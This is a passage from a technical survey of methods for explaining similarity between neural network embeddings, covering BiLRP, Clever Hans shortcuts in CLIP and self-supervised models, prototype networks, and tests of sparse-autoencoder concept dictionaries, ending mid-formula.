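Eberle and colleagues prove that the contributions always add up to the dot product in networks built from rectified linear layers without bias terms. Deletion scores have the same completeness property, apart from the factor of 2. Completeness doesn't determine how the score should be divided. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 because one input adds 3 and another subtracts 1. A setting called γ controls how much extra weight LRP gives to positive contributions. With γ = 0, the two inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5 times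 the neuron's relevance. With γ = 1, they receive 1.2 and −0.2 times its relevance, so the contributions add up to the neuron's full relevance in both cases.

To find out which division is more accurate, the researchers built a test case with a known answer. They trained a small network to reproduce the output of a simple program that counted the matches between two sequences of six digits. The network did this almost perfectly, and each explanation was then compared with the digits that really matched. Two baselines, one of which ignored the network's output, did poorly. BiLRP with γ = 0 came much closer but also produced spurious negative contributions. Setting γ to 0.09 removed many of these and gave the best agreement. A network could in principle compute the right count differently from the program, but this test is still stronger than judging whether a heatmap looks sensible.

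When applied to the last feature layer of VGG-16, BiLRP showed some matches that a person would expect, such as the eyes of two birds, and others that a person wouldn't. In one pair, the network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture, not from the two large animals that a viewer would have expected to match.

BiLRP can also help researchers choose a layer. For photographs of faces, the similarity at layer 31 came from a few features such as the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 it came from more of the face. The researchers suspected that the later layer had lost information needed to recognise people, so they trained linear classifiers on both layers to check. On a dataset of 605 people, accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31.

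### Similar for the wrong reasons

Two images with the same label can have similar embeddings because of something unrelated to the label. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler.

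Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to check whether networks that learn without class labels treat examples as similar for the wrong reasons. They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. It gave similar embeddings to pairs of chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, which seems right, but the similarity came from text-like annotations on the scans.

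A classifier that used these embeddings to detect COVID-19 had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The scans came from two collections. The classifier was right about every test image from the older one, which contained no COVID-19 cases. On the more varied collection, which had both positive and negative scans, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans. The 40% is a rough estimate because the test set had only 25 negative scans from that collection. To find the fault from accuracy alone, someone would have had to know which collection each scan came from, whereas BiLRP required only the images and the network.

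The researchers also examined three general-purpose networks, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, on photographs of trucks and fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar vectors to different crops of the same photograph. For two garbage trucks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks, but CLIP relied on a logo in the corner. For fish, all three networks relied on the people in the pictures and hardly responded to the fish. CLIP focused on faces in particular.

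To measure the loss of accuracy, they trained classifiers on each network's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish, then tested the classifiers on images where the logo or the presence of a person no longer helped predict the class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an ordinary network trained on labels for comparison.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
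|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely affected the other models, as expected from the BiLRP explanations. The researchers then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2%. This is good evidence that the explanation had identified a real cause, because the researchers used it to decide what to remove, and the removal raised accuracy with the logo.

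The fish results are less clear. Accuracy also fell by 2 points for the network trained on labels, so fish may be harder to classify when people are in the picture. That could explain most of CLIP's 2.7-point drop, but Barlow Twins' 7.5-point drop is much harder to explain this way.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to how the networks learn. CLIP has to match images to text, and written words and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise two crops of a photograph as the same, and a person in the centre is often enough. This matters for the choice of explanation method, because a concept list made for trucks might include wheels and cabs but leave out logos, which BiLRP can highlight without anyone having listed them. Someone still has to identify what the highlighted region contains.

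### Networks that classify by likeness

A prototype network makes similarity part of the classification itself. The best-known example, ProtoPNet, stores small patches of training images as prototypes, usually ten per class. It compares each prototype p with every location in a new image's hidden representation. If the smallest distance it finds is d, the similarity score is

s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)],

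where ε is a very small positive number. A distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The network multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. Unlike the cosine between two images in an ordinary classifier, these similarities directly determine the label.

The stored patch shows what the network is comparing with the image but not which of its properties count. To find out which ones do, Nauta and colleagues made five kinds of alteration to images like that of the spotted catbird:

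- **Hue:** shift all the colours.
- **Saturation:** blend the image with a greyscale copy.
- **Contrast:** blend the image with its average grey.
- **Shape:** bend the image along a wave.
- **Texture:** smooth away fine detail.

The importance of a property for one image is the original similarity score minus the score after altering that property. The property's overall importance for a prototype is the average of these differences over the training images, with more weight on images that closely match the prototype. Without this weighting, the many images with no matching patch would make every property look unimportant.

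Some prototypes matched images on properties a viewer would not expect. One showed webbed red feet, but its score depended on hue much more than on shape, and it also matched the red feet of other species. Another seemed to show a red eye, but its closest matches included black-eyed birds and shared dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked nearly the same, but one relied mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture.

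These alterations can separate properties that a mask would remove together, such as the stripes and colour of a shirt, although smoothing the texture may also blur the shape. The scores also depend on how strong each alteration is. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strengths so that all five alterations moved the hidden representations by the same distance on average. This makes the properties comparable for a given prototype, but a property that the network mostly ignores will get a stronger alteration. The scores therefore can't show which property the network relies on most overall.

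Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, raise a more basic problem. For people to understand a prototype explanation, two patches should be close in the network's layer exactly when they look alike to a person. The researchers tested whether this holds in both directions for ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

They first looked for patches that the network treats as similar but people don't. They chose a prototype of a bird's head that correctly matched the head in a test image. Then they changed each pixel value in the image by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is too little to see. In one example, the prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had for the head. The network still predicted the right species. Changes like these have to be designed for the purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that such matches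 are common in ordinary photographs.

The other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident when data come from different sources. Before training, the researchers compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. For test images of those species, the scores were high when the image was compressed and fell sharply when it wasn't, although the two versions looked almost the same. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations still showed two similar-looking pieces of bird.

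None of Nauta and colleagues' five alterations was designed to detect this, though smoothing the texture might have given a hint. Their method allows new alterations, and changing the JPEG quality would be easy to add, but someone would have to suspect the compression first. Hoffmann and colleagues think the problem is most serious in fields like medical imaging, where people are less able to notice that a match makes no sense. They found that training on altered images makes the explanations more robust but reduces accuracy.

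### Adding locations to concepts

Region methods and concept coordinates can be combined, as in Roberts and colleagues' heatmap of the stripe concept. A fuller version could apply BiLRP's multiplication to concepts instead of embedding entries. If two photographs each have a stripe coordinate of 4 and the stripe direction has length 1, stripes contribute 16 to the dot product, ignoring cross terms. Suppose all 4 units in the first photograph come from a shirt, while in the second 3 come from a shirt and 1 from a striped curtain. The two shirts then account for 12 of the 16, and the first shirt and the curtain account for the other 4.

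The concept direction would separate stripes from blue, which a mask can't do. The relevance map would add location, which a concept coordinate lacks, and so separate the shirt from the curtain. If the dictionary misses a contribution, that contribution would still have no name, but applying ordinary BiLRP to the whole score could show where it comes from. If it came from the corner of an X-ray, a person could look there and find the annotation. Compression traces would be harder to identify because they are spread across the image and barely visible.

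## Whether the explanation reflects what the network computes

Suppose an explanation attributes the similarity of two shirts mainly to stripes. Someone who trusts it may accept up to four claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The dictionary rebuilds the layer | Compare the hidden representations with their reconstructions |
| The contributions account for the similarity score | Add up the contributions and compare the total with the network's own score |
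| Deleting a concept changes the score as predicted | Remove the stripes, preferably from the picture as well as the hidden representation, and recompute the score |
| The network uses the concept for its label | Remove the concept from the hidden representation, run the rest of the network and compare the label scores |

### Rebuilding the layer

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the total variance of the hidden representations. When one direction holds most of the variance, this fraction can be low even if the other directions are poorly reconstructed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single direction held 96% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but that was 34% of the variance outside the dominant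 direction. If concepts such as stripes and necklines lie in the remaining directions, the autoencoder may have missed a third of what an explanation needs.

Small residuals also matter more for same-label pairs, because their vectors are close together. Suppose every vector has length 1 and every residual has length 0.1, which is 1% of the vector's squared length. The distance between two rebuilt vectors can then differ from the true distance by up to 0.2. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so in the worst case the residuals account for the whole distance between them.

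Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial vectors with 100 entries. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200, and the auto-encoders had the correct number of concepts and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of auto-encoder explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

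When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none. This result may not apply to the TopK dictionaries that Roberts and colleagues use for garments, because the artificial directions occurred independently of each other, unlike collars and sleeves.

### Accounting for the score

Roberts and colleagues tested whether the network's similarity score can be recovered from their deletion scores. They computed deletion scores for 3,000 random pairs of images and fitted a linear regression on 80% of the pairs to predict the similarity score. On the other 20%, the average R² across six vision networks was 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for negative Euclidean distance. They report 0.88 and 0.85 for CSIM, the earlier method that multiplies the two codes.

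The deletion scores came from 1,500 concepts, while the CSIM figures match its results with 500, which makes the comparison less direct. The paper's appendix gives the full set. Each cell below shows R² for the cosine measure, then for the Euclidean measure. The last column is for a version that blurs the picture instead of editing the hidden representation.

| Concepts | Deletion scores | CSIM products | Blurring |
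|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 / 0.95 | −866 / −899 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| 1,500 | 0.94 / 0.87 | −6,779 / −5,839 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
| 2,000 | −14.8 / −230 | −419,202 / −268,497 | 0.66 / 0.77 |

With equal numbers of concepts, the deletion scores beat CSIM by a wider margin than in the headline figures. But with 2,000 concepts, the R² for the deletion scores falls to −14.8, which means that the squared error was almost 16 times what it would have been if the regression had predicted the average score for every pair.

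The collapse probably happened because the regression overfit. It had only 2,400 training pairs, so with 2,000 concepts it had nearly as many coefficients as examples. CSIM probably fails sooner because the product of two sparse codes is mostly zeros, so only a few pairs determine each coefficient. The collapse makes R² a poor way to compare dictionaries of different sizes, but it isn't evidence that larger dictionaries give worse explanations.

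A high R² is also easier to get than it seems. If the reconstruction is exact, the deletion scores for the dot product add up to twice the similarity. A regression that gives every concept a coefficient of ½ would then have an R² of 1, whatever the concepts are.

For the two dog photographs with vectors (2.6, 0.8) and (2, 0), the fur and grass directions gave deletion scores of 9.2 and 1.2. If we instead treat each entry of the vector as a concept, the scores are 10.4 and 0. Both pairs add up to 10.4, and half of that is 5.2, the correct dot product. This match shows that the arithmetic is right, but not which dictionary describes the dogs better or whether the network uses fur for anything.

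The cosine and the Euclidean distance come with no such guarantee, so the results for those measures provide some evidence that the effects of separate deletions stay close to additive. A stricter test would compare the plain sum of the deletion scores with a suitable multiple of the network's score, without a regression. Regression can give stripes a coefficient of 2 and necklines a coefficient of 0.1, but readers of the ranked list see the unweighted scores.

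### Deleting and swapping concepts

The method obtains its numbers by deleting a direction from a hidden representation and recomputing the score, so repeating the calculation can't confirm them. An informative test needs some outside knowledge of what the inputs contain.

Roberts and colleagues knew which concepts each image contained because they made collages of four CIFAR-10 pictures and used the ten classes as the concepts. They looked for training settings that produced a dictionary of ten directions, each reliably detecting a different class. With the best TopK settings, detection accuracy ranged from 90% for SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, to 99.8% for a vision transformer. These conditions were favourable, since a dictionary for real garments may not have one direction per property.

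Their main test swaps concepts. Suppose collage A contains a truck where B contains a frog, and the other pictures are the same. With u and w as the coordinates of A and B, the swap is

a′ = a − u_truck v_truck + w_frog v_frog and b′ = b − w_frog v_frog + u_truck v_truck.

If the two directions capture the pictures fully, a′ should match b and b′ should match a, so the similarity score should stay the same. With cosine similarity, the median score after swapping was within 10% of the original for every type of auto-encoder, whether the collages differed in two, four or six pictures. The same was true of nearly all the Euclidean results. Full recovery was impossible because the concepts don't record where in the collage a picture is.

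However, a dictionary whose directions are too short to change either vector would also get 100% recovery on this test, because the score of A with B equals the score of B with A. The test does detect a halfway swap, which reduces the distance between the two vectors to zero. Comparing a′ directly with b would distinguish a full swap from no swap.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the concept directions have no effect on the score. The researchers took pairs of collages that shared a concept and deleted that concept from one collage in each pair. This lowered the cosine by an average of 7% when the two collages had all the same pictures and 21% when six pictures differed. The score fell in 91% to 95% of pairs for the cosine and 86% to 95% for the Euclidean measure. However, the experiment had no control in which the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. Such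 a control matters most for collages with the same pictures, since almost any change to one of two nearly identical vectors makes them less similar.

The researchers also checked whether deletion produces vectors unlike any the network normally produces. Masking pixels is commonly criticised for this. They used two measures, and on both a lower value means a smaller departure from the original vectors. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the original vectors would have to move to match the distribution of the altered ones. The out-of-distribution score compares each altered vector's distance to its nearest original neighbour with the usual distance between neighbours. The table gives the results for DINOv2 on collages.

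| Change | 1-Wasserstein distance | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept deletion | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Heavy blur | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| White pixels | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| Black pixels | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Random pixels | 0.55 | 1.71 |

Deletion did at least as well as every pixel change in all six networks. On photographs of garments, it was better on average once the dictionary had about 200 concepts.

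Both measures favour small changes, though, and making no change at all would give the best possible 1-Wasserstein distance. This may be why the results improved with larger dictionaries, in which each concept usually accounts for less of the vector. The researchers repeated the comparison with weaker pixel changes, but a fair test would compare a deletion and a mask that lower the similarity score by the same amount. The results support deletion as a gentler way to alter a representation, but they don't show that it isolates the right property.

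Evidence from research on topics other than similarity is less encouraging. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests 15 sparse dictionaries as ways to change one property of a hidden representation. Thirteen did worse than the simpler method of adding the difference between two group means, and reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would do well. The study covers one model and one property, but its results are a reason to compare any stripe direction with the difference between the means for examples with and without stripes.

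### Similarity without an effect on the label

A concept can pass all these tests and still have no effect on the label. Suppose a classifier scores "shirt" with the weight vector (0.8, −0.6), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents a studio background. Their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so adding any multiple of the background direction to a photograph's vector leaves its shirt score unchanged.

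Suppose two photographs have the vectors (4.6, 2.8) and (3.8, 3.4). Each contains 5 units of background, and their shirt scores are 2 and 1. The background contributes 5 × 5 = 25 to their dot product of 27, and the shirt direction, which determines the label, contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Deleting the background from the first photograph lowers the dot product to 2 but doesn't change that photograph's shirt score. "Both have a studio background" is therefore the correct explanation of the similarity, but it would be a false explanation of the label.

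Large networks can have many directions that change the cosine without changing any class probability. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries, and a classifier for 1,000 classes depends only on the differences between class scores. These differences involve at most 999 independent directions, so at least 1,049 have no effect on the probabilities. A particular network's representations may or may not vary much in those directions, and in a network in full neural collapse they would not vary within a class at all.

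With a linear head, it is simple to test whether the classifier uses a concept to assign a label, because deleting concept k lowers the score for class c by u_k(w_c·v_k). At an earlier layer, one has to run the rest of the network on the altered vector. In a test of this kind, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the text-sensitive parts of CLIP, and the logo stopped misleading the truck classifier. For a network such as DINOv3, which learned without labels, whether a concept affects the label has no answer until someone adds a classifier.

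### What the completeness guarantees prove

Kůr and colleagues give the most general results on how reconstruction relates to a network's output. They use "completeness" in two senses. Model completeness means that the concept coordinates contain enough information to recover the output. Attribution completeness means that the concepts' contributions add up to the output. This is closer to what "completeness" usually means for similarity scores.

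Their framework treats any method with a dictionary as an encoder E and a decoder D attached to one layer. Replacing the hidden representation with its reconstruction turns the network f = g ∘ h into

f_A = g ∘ D ∘ E ∘ h.

They then define three errors, each a root mean square over a set of inputs:

- **Reconstruction error (RE):** the distance between the hidden representation and its reconstruction.
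- **Fidelity error (FE):** the difference between the outputs of f and f_A.
- **Model completeness error (MCE):** the smallest difference from f that any prediction head could achieve using only the concept coordinates.

The main result is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L_g × RE,

where L_g is the largest factor by which the head g can magnify a change in its input. The first inequality holds because g ∘ D is one of the heads that could read the coordinates. The second holds because the head can magnify a reconstruction error by at most L_g. For the single shirt score above, L_g is the length of (0.8, −0.6), which is 1. A residual of length 0.1 can therefore change the score by at most 0.1, and a residual along the background direction doesn't change it at all.

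The paper considers three rules for measuring a concept's contribution to a class score: add the concept to an empty code, remove it from the full code, or multiply its coordinate by the output's sensitivity to that coordinate. If the decoder and the head are both linear apart from a constant, the three rules give the same contributions, which sum with a baseline to the output of f_A. The only remaining error is then the difference between f_A and the original network. If either the decoder or the head is curved, the rules can disagree, and the paper bounds the resulting error by how quickly the slope changes.

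Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on a ResNet-50 with five ways of learning concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound at the last layer before the output, and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. With a curved decoder, the bound on the contributions was of little practical use because it ranged from about 1,700 to 2,700, while the errors in adding up the contributions were below 5.

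They attribute the gap at the last layer to the direction of the reconstruction errors, which lie mostly in directions to which the head is insensitive. This helps when explaining labels but not similarity, because errors in those directions also affect the cosine. Explaining similarity would require a bound that involves the residuals of both inputs, like the limit of 0.2 on the distance in the earlier example.

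The guarantees also don't depend on what the concepts mean. If each neuron counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and, for a linear head, every error above is zero, but people may not be able to interpret the neurons. The paper says that the meaning of concepts must be evaluated separately.

### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

Running a test on an untrained network can show whether the result depends on anything a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse auto-encoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the concepts and scored the descriptions, much as Paulo and Belrose did.

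Heap and colleagues found that the scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores were close to chance. Concepts in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while concepts in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary has found learned features, but they don't claim that dictionaries for trained networks fail to find any.

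A concept-based explanation of similarity can be correct even when the network's weights are random. Such a network can still turn two sentences containing "goldfinch" into similar vectors, and "both contain the word goldfinch" would then correctly explain their cosine similarity. But the explanation wouldn't be evidence that training taught the network anything about goldfinches.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. The table shows results for one type of auto-encoder, with about 160 active concepts per token, on the language model Gemma 2 2B. "Detection" measures how accurately the best single concept recognises properties such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" measures how well changing the code alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

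| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper reports that the baselines match trained dictionaries, with a description score of 0.88 for directions kept near a random start and 0.90 for the trained version. "Match" overstates the result, because no single baseline does well on every measure. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for detection and 20 for editing. The small size of the detection gap is more worrying, since even a random dictionary comes close to a good score.

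The most successful baseline is also less random than described. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction within that limit can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline with fixed random directions is a cleaner control, and it does much worse at editing.

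Some tests separate trained and random dictionaries more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points to a task in which a model must name the recipient to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Dictionaries with fixed random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answer with a few changes to the code. Tests that change a specific computation may therefore be more informative than average scores for descriptions.

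Similarity explanations need a control of this kind, and Roberts and colleagues don't report one. One possible design comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which matches symbols by their codes and, as a control, replaces the trained encoder with a random one of the same width and similar average sparsity. Before the test, the researchers decided to keep their claim about learned concepts only if the trained codes did significantly better than the random ones in at least 12 of 16 comparisons.

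Even this control was imperfect. The random codes averaged about as many active entries as the trained ones (123 against 128), but half had 50 or fewer, and 11% of the random features were never active on the sample used to set the sparsity. A similar control for garments could test whether a random dictionary finds other striped pairs as often as a trained one does.

### Concepts that lie on curves

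All these tests assume that a concept is a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts instead lie on manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes within the layer. Nearby points on these shapes have similar meanings. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved a representation from a typical Wednesday to a typical Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

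A dictionary can capture a curve with a small, fixed group of directions that together rebuild every point, or tile it with many directions that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of auto-encoder on one layer of Llama and found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which more directions than necessary cover overlapping stretches. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some concepts for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

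This can make a list of shared concepts misleading. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Wednesday and Thursday are then about 51 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.62. If the dictionary has one direction per day, their codes share no active concept, so the whole 0.62 is a cross term, and multiplying the codes gives no reason for the similarity. Concept deletion gives 0.62 to "Wednesday" and 0.62 to "Thursday", which adds up correctly but doesn't show that the two days are close because they are neighbours in the week.

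Two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane would give the same total, but how it is split between them would depend on where they point, as with the two dictionaries for (3, 1) and (1, 3). Bhalla and colleagues suggest that retraining changes individual concepts for a similar reason, since different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well.

Bhalla and colleagues themselves say that the mismatch isn't enough to reject sparse auto-encoders, because a code that rebuilds the layer well must preserve its geometry. Their complaint is that the code spreads the geometry over many concepts. The first-order approximation that Roberts and colleagues appeal to seems reasonable for stripes, which range from faint to bold, but less so for hue, which runs in a circle. The framework of Kůr and colleagues doesn't require one number per concept, so its guarantees still hold when a whole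 group of coordinates counts as a single concept.

Treating groups as concepts requires a way to find them. Bhalla and colleagues look at which concepts are active together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one is. The cosine between directions is a poor guide because two directions that together capture a curve may be at right angles. In Llama, their method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call it a workaround because a concept that responds to several unrelated things can blur the groups.

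Once a group is known, we can easily compute its contribution to a dot product by rebuilding the group's part of each vector and taking the dot product of the two parts. This includes all the cross terms inside the group, so Wednesday and Thursday get 0.62 for "day of the week" whichever directions the dictionary learned. Overlap with concepts outside the group still has to be reported separately.

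## Whether people read the concepts correctly

Tests of faithfulness don't depend on what the concepts are called, but people rely on the names to understand an explanation, and a name can be wrong. Suppose someone names a coordinate "stripes" after looking at the images that activate it most. The coordinate rises by 1 for each unit of stripe, but it also rises by 2 whenever the studio wall is visible. Two plain shirts in front of the wall then have a coordinate of 2 each. If the concept direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, "stripes" contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to their dot product, and deleting it lowers the dot product by exactly 4. The arithmetic is right, but a reader would conclude that the network had detected stripes on two plain shirts.

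### Alignment with a person's vocabulary

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat whether people read concepts correctly as a separate problem from faithfulness. They call a concept aligned when the reader takes its name to mean what the machine's coordinate represents. Alignment therefore depends on the reader. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

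To define alignment, they imagine a person who has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as colour or shape, and who watches the coordinates while turning the knobs. An aligned coordinate u_j has the form

u_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j),

where H_π(j) is one of the person's concepts, N_j is independent noise and μ_j is a function that meets two conditions:

1. While H_π(j) stays fixed, changing the person's other concepts doesn't change u_j.
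2. Turning up H_π(j) always raises u_j on average, or always lowers it.

The "stripes" coordinate above fails the first condition because the wall changes it. A coordinate that is high for small and large objects but low for medium ones could meet the first condition and fail the second. Several coordinates may follow the same concept and still meet both conditions.

Alignment doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A separately trained detector could identify stripes exactly as people do and still explain nothing about a network that ignores stripes.

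### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a coordinate named for one concept also carries information about others. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of a white shape on a black background. A model learns to detect shape and size from labelled pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. The researchers then freeze the model, move the shapes around, and try to predict from the shape and size coordinates whether each shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. If the predictions are better than chance, information about position has leaked into the coordinates.

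Researchers usually check whether the coordinates match their labels, but this can miss leakage. The model may classify every shape correctly while its "shape" coordinate also shifts a little with position. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the best predictor that uses the coordinates with the best one that doesn't. For garments, one could try to predict the background from the stripe coordinate. The test images would have to combine stripes and backgrounds at random, because otherwise even a perfect stripe coordinate could predict a background that often occurs with stripes.

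*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) found something similar with experts. Its search tool, SMILY, finds tissue images similar to one that a pathologist is examining. Sliders move the query along concept activation vectors, so setting "fused glands" to +0.5 adds half of that concept's vector to the query's embedding. The researchers showed a pathologist the search results without the concept names and asked which concepts the sliders had changed. The pathologist identified most of them, but for fused glands also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands biologically.

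At its highest setting, the same slider sometimes returned benign tissue whose small dots looked like heavily fused glands. When pathologists moved a slider toward less "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands, but some results had no glands at all. The researchers dealt with this by training the vector against examples of the opposite concept instead of random images.

### Checking coordinates against human labels

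*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that comes close to turning the imagined knobs. It needs no new participants because it uses existing human labels for images, including labels for 312 bird attributes.

The first part matches coordinates to labels. It treats each coordinate as on or off and scores the match by F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of images with the coordinate on that have the attribute, and recall R is the share of images with the attribute that turn the coordinate on. Since an auto-encoder may split one attribute among several coordinates, the method can choose more than one:

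1. Pick the coordinate that best matches the labelled images.
2. Set aside the labelled images it covers and pick the coordinate that best matches the rest.
3. Count the attribute as present if any chosen coordinate is on.
4. Stop when another coordinate would no longer raise F1, or after three coordinates in the main tests.

Suppose four of ten birds have striped bellies. One coordinate is on for two of them and for no other bird, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A second is on for the other two and for one plain bird. Predicting stripes when either coordinate is on gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

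The "any" rule works when different coordinates cover different birds. It works less well in an example from Klotz and colleagues, where one coordinate responds to stripes and another to the belly. The rule would then accept any bird with stripes or a visible belly.

A good match can also come from a correlation, for instance if birds with striped bellies tend to sit in reeds. The second part of the benchmark therefore uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The researchers used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which, say, a plain breast becomes spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes from which it removed one kind of object. The perturbation score is

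TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the on-off state of the coordinates matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed one. If the "spotted" coordinates switch on in 40% of pairs, the "plain" ones switch off in 30%, and none move the wrong way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added. The edits aren't perfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

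Klotz and colleagues tested four types of auto-encoder with 128 to 4,096 concepts on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. When they replaced the trained auto-encoders with an untrained one, both scores fell clearly, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Allowing several coordinates per attribute gave better matches than allowing only one. But all the auto-encoders matched the labels much worse than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, so the coordinates miss much of what the layer contains.

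Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK auto-encoders on birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 concepts, while the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On everyday scenes, the perturbation score declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four types of auto-encoder. The researchers recommend moderate sizes, which is a reason to check the 1,500 TopK concepts that Roberts and colleagues use for garments, although the best size evidently depends on the data and the auto-encoder.

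The benchmark also includes a check related to leakage, in which coordinates matched to unedited attributes stayed stable. But on-off values can't show whether a boldly striped belly gets a higher coordinate than a faintly striped one, as the second condition for alignment requires. The labels also represent the annotators' vocabulary, which may differ from the reader's. A coordinate for a property that nobody labelled will have no proper match, even if the property is clear.

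### When the list lacks a concept

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a concept missing from the list upsets the expected relations between the named ones. In its example, a traveller believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. Getting closer to one pole should mean getting farther from the other. Diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which the traveller cannot explain without the concept of depth.

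Formally, take the directions of two named concepts, r and l, and an unnamed direction j from a sparse auto-encoder. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj),

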